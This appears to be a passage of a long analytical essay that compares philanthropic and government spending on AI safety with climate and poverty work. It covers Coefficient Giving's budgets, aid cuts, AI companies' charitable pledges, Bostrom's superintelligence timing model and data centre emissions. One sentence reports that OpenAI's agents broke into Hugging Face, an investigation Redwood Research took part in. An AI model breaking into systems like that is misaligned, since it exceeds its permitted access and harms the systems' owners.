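Governments spend far more on poverty than charities spend on any of these causes. Official development aid, which is grants and cheap loans from governments to poorer countries, was about $212 billion in 2024, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. That figure includes some money spent within donor countries, such as on housing refugees. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimated that governments, development banks and foundations together provided about $39 billion for health in poorer countries in 2025.

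Companies spend even more on building AI. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta made capital investments of roughly $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres for AI. In early 2026, they planned to spend well over $600 billion that year.

| Money | Latest yearly figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 | One funder's commitments, some of them for several years |
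| Grants by GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) count | $418 million in 2025; about $1 billion expected in 2026 | One organisation's grants, mostly for health in poor countries |
| Climate philanthropy (ClimateWorks) | $11.7–18.4 billion in 2024 | Gifts from foundations and individuals to cut emissions |
| Health aid | About $39 billion in 2025 | Money from governments, development banks and foundations |
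| Official development aid | About $212 billion in 2024 | Government grants and cheap loans for all purposes, including health |
| Capital investment by four technology companies | Roughly $400 billion in 2025 | Data centres and other assets, not all for AI |
| Clean energy investment (Menon and Dooley) | $2.2 trillion in 2025 | Mostly commercial investment |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. In 2024, donors gave between 70 and 110 times as much to climate mitigation as Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety. Under the three-factor method, this gap favours AI safety, but the argument weakens as the field grows. If returns are logarithmic and the whole field has grown as fast as Coefficient Giving's grants, an extra dollar in 2026 does about a sixth as much good as it did in 2024. But faster progress in AI may have created more useful work to pay for, as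 Coefficient Giving would argue.

### The cuts to foreign aid

Aid is shrinking while money for AI safety grows. The OECD recorded a fall in aid of about 7% in 2024 and in mid-2025 expected a further fall of 9 to 17% that year. In 2026, Coefficient Giving wrote that global aid was falling faster than at any point on record. Health aid dropped by about a fifth (roughly $10.5 billion) between 2024 and 2025, mostly because of American cuts. The Trump administration closed USAID, the main American aid agency, in July 2025 after cancelling most of its programmes. A study published in *The Lancet* that summer projected about 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if the American cuts lasted. Such a projection depends on how much of the money other governments and donors replace.

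The American administration said it was cutting aid to end waste and put national interests first. Britain is reducing aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to spend more on defence. Fear of superintelligence doesn't explain these cuts. If Coefficient Giving had put its entire 2025 AI safety budget into health aid, the money would have replaced about 3% of what health aid lost that year.

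Three per cent of a very large loss is still a lot of people. At $5,000 a life, $351 million would save about 70,000. The cuts have also probably raised the opportunity cost of AI safety, because they left some cheap ways of saving lives without a funder. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, named the retreat of government aid as one reason why Coefficient Giving was finding more good opportunities. (Alexander Berger is its chief executive.)

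### How Coefficient Giving has divided its money

AI safety competes with poverty relief most directly inside Coefficient Giving, where the same people choose between them. Most of its money comes from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who plan to give away nearly all of their fortune within their lifetimes. Tuna says, in an account published by Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that they are approaching a "spend-down rate", which is fast enough to use up the fortune. When donors plan to give away nearly everything, the money they spend on AI would almost certainly have gone to another good cause eventually.

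*Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger 2023) reports that the organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended more than $650 million in grants in 2022. That year it committed $350 million to programmes recommended by GiveWell. In 2023 it committed only $300 million to such programmes for the next three years, or $100 million a year.

Berger and Oehlsen, who announced the reduction, gave several reasons for it. The organisation's assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021. It had found more good opportunities to reduce global catastrophic risks, such as those from AI and engineered diseases. It had also started new programmes within global health and policy, such as one on air pollution in South Asia, which it expected to do more good per dollar than the last few grants on GiveWell's list. At GiveWell's figure of about $5,000 per death prevented, a reduction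 of $250 million a year means about 50,000 fewer deaths prevented each year. AI accounts for only part of the reduction, and Berger and Oehlsen did not say how much.

Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, reasoned that health grants tend to be about equally cost-effective, so many of them lie just above the "bar", the minimum standard for funding. When a funder has less money and raises the bar slightly, many health grants fall below it. Grants against catastrophic risks vary much more in cost-effectiveness, so the same change excludes fewer of them. Health programmes would therefore have lost more than AI safety when the organisation's assets fell, even if nobody there had changed their mind about AI.

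FTX's collapse in late 2022 also strengthened the case for funding work on catastrophic risks. Bankman-Fried's charitable fund had been a large donor to that work, and Open Philanthropy had expected it to eventually give tens of billions of dollars. Its loss cut the field's expected future funding by more than half. If returns are logarithmic, this made each remaining dollar more than twice as valuable. Berger also came to expect larger effects from AI after its rapid progress in those years.

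Money did not move from mosquito nets to AI straight away. Berger reported that grants against catastrophic risks had hardly increased by the end of 2023, because the organisation was hiring staff first. The increase came later:

| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million in part of the year |
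| GiveWell's recommendations | About $100 million | About $100 million | $1 billion |

(The first two figures for GiveWell are the planned yearly rate of the three-year commitment. Coefficient Giving also funds other health work.)

By 2025, support for GiveWell's programmes had fallen far below its 2022 level while AI safety funding was growing quickly, much as critics would expect. Both then rose. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it was raising its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, and called the increase "a one-off surge" (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It has also announced its largest grant to date, $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, made jointly with GiveWell. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million, for a new research organisation called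 Resolution.

The surge came mainly because Coefficient Giving expects much more money for global health in the coming years, from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation and from other donors. It would rather save lives now, while this is relatively cheap, than wait until many funders are competing for the same programmes. It therefore raised the most it will pay to save a year of healthy life from about $50 in 2023 to $100 now. Berger's reasoning for the earlier cut applies in reverse, so health programmes gain most when the bar for grants falls.

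AI was a secondary reason for Coefficient Giving to give more to health. The funder thinks that very advanced AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world so rich that poor countries will need less help later, which is a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner. In this case, taking AI seriously increased spending on malaria and vaccines by moving it earlier, which may leave less for later years.

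Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that by September 2026 Coefficient Giving was on course to give away about $2 billion that year, up from just over $1 billion in 2025. Its commitments to AI safety and GiveWell alone add up to about $2 billion, so either the final total will be higher or some of the money will go out in later years.

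AI safety did not displace an existing climate budget at this organisation. None of the twelve programmes that Berger described in the 2024 review was devoted to cutting emissions, although some grants through other funders supported climate work. There was still an opportunity cost, because Moskovitz and Tuna could have spent the money on fighting climate change instead.

### Money that had no other charitable use

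Most people who fund AI safety have not published a ranked list of causes, so it is harder to say what they would otherwise have done with the money. Some would have given it to a university or a hospital in a rich country, and some would have kept it. In those cases, funding AI safety took no money away from climate work or the poor.

Britain and the United States have set up institutes that test AI models, and these cost very little compared with aid. The British institute costs tens of millions of pounds a year, while cuts to British aid will save about £6 billion a year. If ministers closed the institute, the Treasury would have no particular reason to give the savings to poor countries. Berger told Smith that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that philanthropy has paid for expertise that regulators may need later.

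Investment in building AI is even less likely to have been available for charity. People who buy shares in an AI company want a return, and without that company they would probably buy other shares. The same is true of most of the $2.2 trillion invested in clean energy, but AI could compete with clean energy for funding. A bank or an electricity company that finances a data centre may have less money for a wind farm. Data centres and wind farms also need some of the same engineers and grid connections.

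### Gates's memo and the gifts of other billionaires

Climate change and poverty also compete with each other for money. Gates addressed this in *Three tough truths about climate*, a memo he published on 28 October 2025, shortly before the UN climate conference in Brazil. He wrote that climate change would have serious consequences, especially for the poorest countries, but would not end civilisation. He thought governments and donors paid too much attention to temperature and too little to how well people live. Since poverty and disease remain the biggest problems for most poor people, he wanted the limited money for helping them to go where it would do the most good, which often means vaccines or better crops.

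Gates's main evidence was that richer and healthier people cope better with heat, floods and failed harvests. He cited the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab, which found that projected deaths from climate change fall by more than half when the expected economic growth of poor countries is included. He told reporters he would accept an extra 0.1°C of warming in exchange for ending malaria. He still supported cutting emissions and wanted heavy investment to make clean technology as cheap as the polluting kind.

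Critics replied that this was a false choice. The economist Jeffrey Sachs argued that the world can afford both to reduce poverty and to move away from fossil fuels, so it need not set one against the other. Others pointed out that warming keeps people poor by destroying crops and homes. President Trump treated Gates's memo as an admission that climate change was a hoax, which Gates called a gross misreading.

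Sachs is right about what the world could afford, but the budgets Gates had in mind are much smaller. Much of the public money that rich countries provide for climate projects in poor countries counts as aid, so in a shrinking aid budget a solar plant can displace a vaccination programme. Gates's argument applies well to those budgets, but much less to a rich country's own emissions, which the country can often reduce through regulation or commercial investment without spending aid money. His comparison with malaria shows only how he values the two outcomes. A donor would also need to know how much it costs to end malaria and to prevent a tenth of a degree of warming.

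Gates has put far more money into health than into AI safety. In May 2025 he promised to give away almost all his remaining wealth and to close the Gates Foundation in 2045. He expects it to spend another $200 billion by then. Its budget is about $9 billion a year, mostly for improving health and reducing poverty. Warren Buffett, the investor, has given the foundation more than $40 billion.

Other very rich people have made large climate gifts. In 2020 Amazon founder Jeff Bezos pledged $10 billion to be spent by 2030. Laurene Powell Jobs, widow of Apple co-founder Steve Jobs, committed $3.5 billion to climate work, and venture capitalist John Doerr gave Stanford University $1.1 billion for a school of sustainability. Michael Bloomberg has put about $1 billion into a campaign against fossil-fuel power in the United States. Most of these donors made their fortunes in technology, and their giving,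 at least up to 2025, doesn't fit the idea that technology billionaires care about AI instead of climate or poverty. Bezos's pledge averages $1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

### The new AI fortunes

Money from the AI companies themselves could change the balance. On 18 October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Its seven co-founders had already pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and about half its employees take part in a scheme where the company matches the shares they pledge to charity. Early employees could get three shares for each one they pledged, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Anthropic says these commitments total roughly a fifth of its shares.

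Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq a month later, on 19 November. It sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a first sale of shares (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Its valuation briefly passed $2 trillion. The shares closed the day at $97, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). Three days later, KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* put the valuation at $1.5 trillion.

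Such figures differ partly because some include shares that employees have yet to receive, so the number of shares is a safer starting point. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement, in a filing with the US securities regulator, that the company contributed 846,840,960 shares.

| Stake | Price or valuation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund | $83 a share, the sale price | $70 billion |
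| Anthropic's fund | $97 a share, the first day's close | $82 billion |
| Anthropic's fund | $2 trillion, a valuation investors hoped for in October | About $100 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI | About $500 billion, at OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 | About $130 billion |

If the "fifth" refers to the same count of shares as the 5%, the combined pledges of Anthropic, its founders and its staff were worth about $330 billion at the first day's close. Anthropic's board may, but doesn't have to, add up to 2% more to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone and stays there for most of a 120-day period. The starting price is $83, so the first milestone is $124.50.

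The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit organisation that controls OpenAI. It appoints the company's board, and at last year's valuation its OpenAI shares were worth more than the Gates Foundation's endowment, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026).

Both organisations have been fairly vague about where the money will go. Anthropic mentions large donations to existing charities or direct payments to particular groups of people, and its main example is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It will keep most of its AI safety research inside the company. The OpenAI Foundation has said more. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, as part of a long-term commitment of $25 billion, according to Crawford (2026). It named four areas, none of them climate change: curing diseases, jobs and the economy, "AI resilience", and community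 programmes. Its health work will begin with Alzheimer's disease, public health data, and deadly diseases that receive little funding.

Individual founders and employees will decide for themselves where to give, and many have ties to effective altruism. They will probably favour AI safety and global health. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. Berger told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give around $40 billion, as much as four or five Gates Foundations but less than 10% of all American giving.

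That rate of spending is a big assumption. The OpenAI Foundation's first $1 billion is less than 1% of its stake, and at 1% a year the new fortunes would yield under $4 billion. But if donors give anything close to $40 billion, AI safety can't absorb most of it. Coefficient Giving already has more promising projects in the field than people to work on them, so it expects programmes like GiveWell's to receive much more. GiveWell expects that saving a life will cost more as the organisation grows, and it already lowered its minimum standard for grants in 2026.

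One of several criticisms of the pledges is about control. Anthropic set up its fund as a limited liability company it owns, not as a charitable foundation, which would have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year and publish tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profit organisations at Cornell University, told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that as a result "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Anthropic's own board decides what the fund distributes until the company approves other arrangements. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use its shares for lobbying or political gifts.

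The philosopher Kathleen Stock distrusts the donors' reasoning. In *Effective Altruism's big payday* (2026), she observed that people who believe in maximising good can easily persuade themselves that spending on their own comfort serves everybody. Allies of President Trump have attacked the donors' values. Olson reports that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 post in which Amodei judged an adult's death to be perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. Any donor choosing between a programme that saves babies and one that saves their parents has to make such a comparison, though many people find it repellent. The post was about Amodei's own donations and appeared on GiveWell's blog years before Anthropic existed.

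Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, raised the more practical problem that independent scrutiny of AI companies may be best funded when their valuations are high and weakest after a crash. Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, depends on funding from Coefficient Giving, which expects much of its future growth to come from people who own shares in AI companies.

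Poor countries face the same risk. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that much of the future health funding it expects depends on "some extremely volatile assets" and may never arrive. Its assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price collapsed, and its support for GiveWell's programmes dropped sharply the following year. If AI shares fell as far, health programmes would probably lose funding before AI safety did, because many of their grants only just meet the standard for funding.

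## AI as a remedy for climate change and poverty, or a cause of them

Besides affecting poor countries through the share prices that health grants depend on, AI might one day help to end poverty and stop the climate from warming, or it might make both problems worse. Either effect would change the earlier comparisons, which treated superintelligence, climate change and poverty as separate problems.

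### The claim that superintelligence would solve the rest

In September 2024 Sam Altman listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs that AI would eventually make commonplace (Fortune, 2024). Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team, had made a more modest claim in *The World Needs More Intelligence* in January 2024. Ng argued that human intelligence is expensive, because a doctor or tutor takes decades to raise and train, and that AI could make intelligence cheap for everybody. He said more intelligence would help with society's biggest problems, including climate change, but accepted that it wasn't the only thing needed. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, went further, telling an interviewer that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem" than hold AI back, according to ITPro.

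Anyone who concludes from this that superintelligence should come first needs four premises:

1. People can build a superintelligence that does what they want.
2. Climate change and poverty persist mainly because people lack knowledge or technology that it could supply.
3. The benefits would reach poor people.
4. They would arrive in time to prevent much of the harm.

Ng thinks fears of extinction are misplaced, so he readily accepts the first premise. For someone who does fear extinction, the argument supports making AI safe rather than building it quickly. Donors have little reason to fund faster development anyway, since companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it.

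The second premise is doubtful for climate change. Heiman argues in *Don't Wait for AI to "Fix" the Climate Crisis* that people already know what to do: replace fossil fuels with renewable and nuclear power, eat less meat and stop cutting down forests. Recent history partly supports this. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) reports that over about a decade, Britain cut the carbon dioxide from each unit of its electricity by roughly 70%, while India managed about 9%. Britain did this by closing coal plants and more than doubling renewable generation. India could buy the same technology, so the difference has more to do with money, politics and growing demand than with missing inventions. Schmidt himself explained the missed goals by saying "we're not organized to do it", which is a poor reason to rely on a new technology.

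The best answer to this objection is that political will depends partly on cost. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects AI to improve clean energy, carbon removal and laboratory-grown meat until cutting emissions is so cheap that most objections to it lose their force. Cheap solar panels have already had some of this effect. But even if a superintelligence designed a better reactor, people would still have to approve and build it, and coal mine owners would still have reasons to resist.

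Similarly, some deaths among the poor could be prevented with more money for mosquito nets, which are cheap and need no new discovery. New technology could still make delivery much easier. Amodei gives the example of a malaria vaccine that people need only once, or a genetic change that spreads through wild mosquitoes and wipes them out. The genetic change would need a few central decisions instead of a campaign to reach millions of households.

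Amodei is less sure that AI's benefits would reach poor people than that AI would produce them, because he thinks corruption and weak institutions are harder to overcome with intelligence than problems in biology are. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of "powerful AI", by which he means systems smarter than leading experts in most fields. For incomes, he describes a "dream scenario" in which poor countries grow by 20% a year and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's present income per person in five to ten years. The fastest-growing East Asian economies managed about 10% a year. Even at 20%, starting from the roughly $2,000 a year that he cites, average income in sub-Saharan Africa would be only about $5,000 after five years and would take the full ten to reach China's present level.

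At current rates, malaria would kill three to six million people during the five to ten years in which Amodei expects the health benefits of powerful AI to spread, and it would kill more before powerful AI exists. So even someone who accepts all four premises has a good reason to keep buying mosquito nets.

In *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus pointed out that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies and asked whether AI is valuable enough to justify the gamble. If the gamble fails, the extra carbon dioxide will already be in the atmosphere and will keep warming the planet for centuries.

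### Estimates of what AI could save

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that well-documented uses of existing kinds of AI, such as running factories and power grids more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. If the saved energy were as polluting as the average, this would avoid roughly a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about three times what the IEA expects all data centres to emit by then.

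Those savings do not require superintelligence, but they do depend on energy companies adopting the tools. The companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle was a shortage of digital skills. The IEA also expects economic growth from AI to raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which could cancel most or all of the savings.

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) tested the balance over a longer period in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*. They added AI to DICE, a widely used model in which economic growth produces emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming damages the economy. In their version, AI uses a lot of energy and speeds up growth, but also makes production cleaner and helps people adapt to a hotter climate. They compared two futures, one in which AI matters about as much as earlier computers and communications did and one in which it matters as much as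 the Industrial Revolution.

| Result if climate policy stays weak | No AI | AI like earlier computing | AI like the Industrial Revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in income per person by 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100, billion tonnes | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 because of AI | none | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's economic gains lost to climate costs | none | About a fifth | About a quarter |

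With a well-chosen carbon tax, climate costs reduce AI's gains by only 3.6% in the first AI future and 1.1% in the second. Without a stronger policy, AI would have to cut emissions per dollar of output by about 28% in the first future and 90% in the second to cancel its own effect on the climate.

These results are evidence against leaving the climate to AI, since the same technology does far less damage in a world that taxes carbon. Ye and colleagues based AI's ability to cut emissions on existing studies, so their results don't rule out a superintelligence that suddenly makes clean power cheaper than coal everywhere. Most of the economic gain remains even with weak policy, so the results also don't show that AI leaves people worse off on average. But the model doesn't track who receives the gain and who suffers the warming, and much of the damage would fall on poor countries.

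The remedy argument does little to raise AI safety in the ranking, even if all its premises are true. Suppose that some safety work reduces the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points and raises the chance of a good superintelligence by the same amount. The lower risk of extinction saves 820,000 lives on average. If a good superintelligence would end malaria ten years early, the same work also saves about 600 people from malaria on average. The benefit would be much larger if superintelligence also cured ageing, but the argument would then be about how soon superintelligence arrives.

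### What waiting would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people now alive should wait for superintelligence, which might save them or kill them all. His emphasis has changed considerably since his 2014 book. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with fatal heart disease, because everybody now alive will die without it. Critics often compare it to Russian roulette.

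The simplest version of the model has these assumptions:

- Only people who already exist count.
- Without superintelligence, they live another 40 years on average.
- A safe superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, so they would live another 1,400 years on average.
- If the launch fails, everybody dies at once.

If *x* is the probability of failure, launching immediately gives people longer lives on average than never launching when

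*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk, since people could also wait while researchers make the launch safer. In the next version of the model, 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting, and safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. A table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of 8.1 months if the initial risk is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. The delay is short because the harm from waiting nearly equals the benefit. A year of research lowers the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people die in that year who would have survived the launch. With an initial risk of 5%, the best choice is to launch at once, and with 50%, it is to wait 9.4 years.

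However, the death rate in this model is too high. At 2.5% a year, about 205 million people would die annually, but the actual figure is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or slightly under 0.8% of the world's population. The model gives everybody the same chance of dying every year, whereas most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. Using the actual rate in Bostrom's formula changes the best delay at a 20% risk from eight months to about 11 years. The true answer would be a little shorter, because the death rate will rise as today's population ages. At a 5% risk, launching at once is still best under the formula.

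In later versions, Bostrom adds considerations such as a better quality of life after the launch, which shortens the delay, and people caring less about the distant future, which usually lengthens it. He also expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore suggests developing the technology quickly and then perhaps pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as coming too early or pushing the work into military projects. He also says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

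Bostrom claims that people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. People in poor countries can expect fewer remaining years on average, even though their populations are younger. Bostrom argues that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, it should accept a faster schedule.

That conclusion assumes that poor people would get the treatment. If somebody had only a 1% chance of receiving it and would otherwise live the usual 40 years, a safe launch would give them an average of 53.6 years. Launching immediately would then be better for them than never launching only if the risk were below about 25%, while somebody certain of treatment could accept a 97% risk. Unequal access could therefore give the rich the stronger reason to hurry, which is the opposite of Bostrom's claim.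 Bostrom's paper leaves out most questions about who would benefit. The model also leaves out failures in which people survive but a small group uses AI to rule everybody else.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long admired Bostrom's work, criticizes the paper on other grounds. He says it ignores future generations, measures what is good for people mostly by how long and comfortable their lives are, and never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk, and doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 in return for a thousand years of life.

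Other critics, in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on a faint hope of immortality. They also pointed out that many living people care what happens after they die, so even a calculation limited to existing people should include some concern for the future. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people isn't his considered view, but could be one part of a more complicated one. This is a reasonable defence of the exercise, though it means the paper offers governments little guidance. A defender of the paper cited a survey in which people didn't regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

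If the model is roughly right, a long pause would lead to deaths that its supporters need to take into account. Research that makes AI safer without delaying it would not. The argument doesn't make poverty relief a lower priority, however. If a safe superintelligence is coming and everybody will benefit, a child whom a mosquito net saves this year might live for centuries, so on Bostrom's assumptions the net is worth far more than GiveWell's figures imply. Preventing extinction becomes more valuable for the same reason, and the two compare much as before.

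### Electricity and emissions

AI may never deliver the promised cures, but it already uses electricity. In 2025 the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours). That was about 1.7% of world consumption, which was 28,600 terawatt-hours according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Data centres also store files and run websites, so AI accounted for only part of their electricity use, but consumption at those built mainly for AI rose by 50% that year.

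| | Recent figure | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by all data centres (IEA) | 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 | 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world total |
| Emissions from all data centres (IEA) | Roughly 175 million tonnes a year | About 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2% of emissions from electricity |
| Emissions from AI data centres (Xie and colleagues) | 20.4 million tonnes in 2024 | 68.7 million tonnes in 2030 under current policies |

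The world's energy use produces a little under 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. AI data centres would account for about 0.2% of that in 2030, by the estimate in the last row. Xie and colleagues made this estimate by compiling a list of 9,946 data centres, identifying the ones equipped for AI, and matching each to the electricity it uses. They may have missed some AI data centres, since many operators don't disclose what their buildings are for.

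They also left out the emissions from making the equipment. A review, *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), puts these at roughly 30% to 50% of AI's lifetime total. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) attributes most of AI's emissions to manufacturing and mining, now that data centres use energy more efficiently. Even if including manufacturing doubled the 2030 figure, AI would produce less than 0.5% of the world's emissions.

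The trend in emissions is more worrying than the total. New power lines in rich countries can take four to eight years to build, but a company can install gas turbines beside a data centre within weeks. AI data centres would emit 48.3 million tonnes in 2030 instead of 68.7 million if countries cleaned up their grids fast enough to reach net zero by 2050. But Xie and colleagues calculate that even then the extra emissions from on-site power in the United States would exceed those of all AI data centres in other countries.

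Microsoft and Google both promised to reach net zero by 2030, but Microsoft's emissions have risen by 29% since 2020, and Google's rose by 13% in 2023 alone. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) quotes Google's admission that AI may make its emissions harder to cut.

The IEA estimates that if every internet search were a simple question to a chatbot, answering them would take less than 1% of the electricity data centres use now. But making a video or giving an AI agent a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple question. Future demand therefore depends on what people ask AI to do, as well as on how quickly engineers make it more efficient.

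These figures matter less to the ranking of causes than the anger about them suggests. Closing every AI data centre in 2030 would cut world emissions by a fraction of one per cent, so someone who cares only about the climate has much better targets, such as coal plants. The larger danger is that, as in Ye and colleagues' model, AI makes the whole economy grow and governments do little about the emissions. AI's electricity use is also no reason to distrust people who fear superintelligence, since many of them want companies to build fewer data centres.

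### The gap between rich and poor countries

The IEA expects the extra economic growth from AI to be concentrated in high-income countries, especially the United States, because AI helps most with office and professional work. Poorer countries would gain less. AI computing capacity is even more concentrated. Xie and colleagues found that the United States had 67% of the world's identified AI data-centre capacity in 2024.

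A clinic in Kenya can use a model that runs in Virginia, so people can benefit from AI without living near the machines. But the owners collect the profits wherever the users live, and even equal percentage growth would widen the income gap in dollars. Amodei cites incomes of about $75,000 per person in the United States and $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. If AI raised both by 5%, the average American would gain $3,750 and the average person in sub-Saharan Africa $100.

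Amodei also worries about countries that haven't yet industrialised, because machines might do the work that helped other countries escape poverty. He says it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for everybody else.

None of this measures what AI has already done to incomes in poor countries, and cheap medical advice or better crops from AI might matter more to a poor family than to a rich one. But if the projections are right, growth from AI won't reduce the need for aid as quickly as optimists hope. People who expect AI to make the world rich therefore still have reason to give to poor countries and to push for those countries to share in the gains.

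### Where climate campaigners and critics of superintelligence could agree

A limit on new data centres would slow AI development and reduce emissions, so climate campaigners and people who fear superintelligence could both support it. Local communities might join them, because the IEA reports growing resistance from communities that worry about electricity prices and the environment. The two causes have already cooperated to some extent, as in the 2024 open letter from the Future of Life Institute and The Elders.

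An alliance over data centres between climate campaigners and people who fear superintelligence could break down as soon as companies found clean power. Xie and colleagues recommend giving AI data centres faster access to low-carbon electricity. That would satisfy many climate campaigners, but for people who fear superintelligence, it would remove one of the few things now slowing the companies down.

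## Do the rich fear superintelligence for the same reason the poor suffer from climate change?

Some critics would distrust an alliance between climate campaigners and people who fear superintelligence, because they see climate change as a problem of the poor and superintelligence as a worry of the rich. A bolder version of this thought is that the rich fear superintelligence for the same reason the poor suffer from climate change. If so, a billionaire who worries about AI is imagining being in a position that a farmer on a flood plain has been in for years.

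The comparison is slightly uneven because the poor already suffer from climate change, while the rich only fear superintelligence. The reason can be the same only if superintelligence would put the rich in the kind of position that climate change puts the poor in now.

### Where the idea comes from

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, came close to this idea in June 2016. In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, published in the New York Times, Crawford argued that warnings about superintelligence were a distraction from the sexism and racism in software already in use. The closing passage, which Boing Boing reproduced, suggests why some people worried about the wrong threat. It says that the loudest voices in the debate were affluent white men, and "perhaps for them" the biggest threat was an artificially intelligent "apex predator" (an animal that nothing else hunts),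 but that AI already threatened people who faced discrimination. Crawford's summary on Twitter, which the University of Pennsylvania account pennmkse passed on, was blunter and referred to "billionaires".

*Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, by Belshaw, quotes a 2023 Slate interview with Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal. Whittaker argued that people who stress extinction are in effect asking everyone to wait until a danger reaches the most privileged before taking it seriously. She said AI was already harming low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries "on the cusp of climate catastrophe". Around the same time, Hinton told CNN that the harms Timnit Gebru studied were less "existentially serious" than the ones he feared. Whittaker called this stunning, Hasnain reports in *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk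 isn't 'consciousness'*.

Émile Torres made the most direct claim about motives on the day the one-sentence statement appeared. In HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023), Torres says the elite care about extinction because it would affect them, and that dangers to marginalised people don't attract such signatures.

Neither Crawford nor Whittaker added that the poor suffer from climate change for the same reason. Whittaker mentioned people close to climate catastrophe, but described them as victims of AI.

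Someone who fears extinction can reply to Whittaker that a danger to everybody is a danger to low-wage workers too. But a narrower version of Whittaker's point still holds. A society that acts on threats only once they reach its most privileged members will act too late on any threat that reaches them last, such as climate change. Torres accepts that marginalised people would die along with everyone else, but says they also lose if money goes to preventing "hypothetical" disasters. That is true if the disasters are imaginary, but marginalised people benefit from preventing real ones.

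Crawford's image of a predator can support at least three explanations of the fear. Prey can't pay a predator to go away, it doesn't care what they want, and its arrival pushes whatever was at the top of the food chain down a place. So the "same reason" in the parallel could be any of these:

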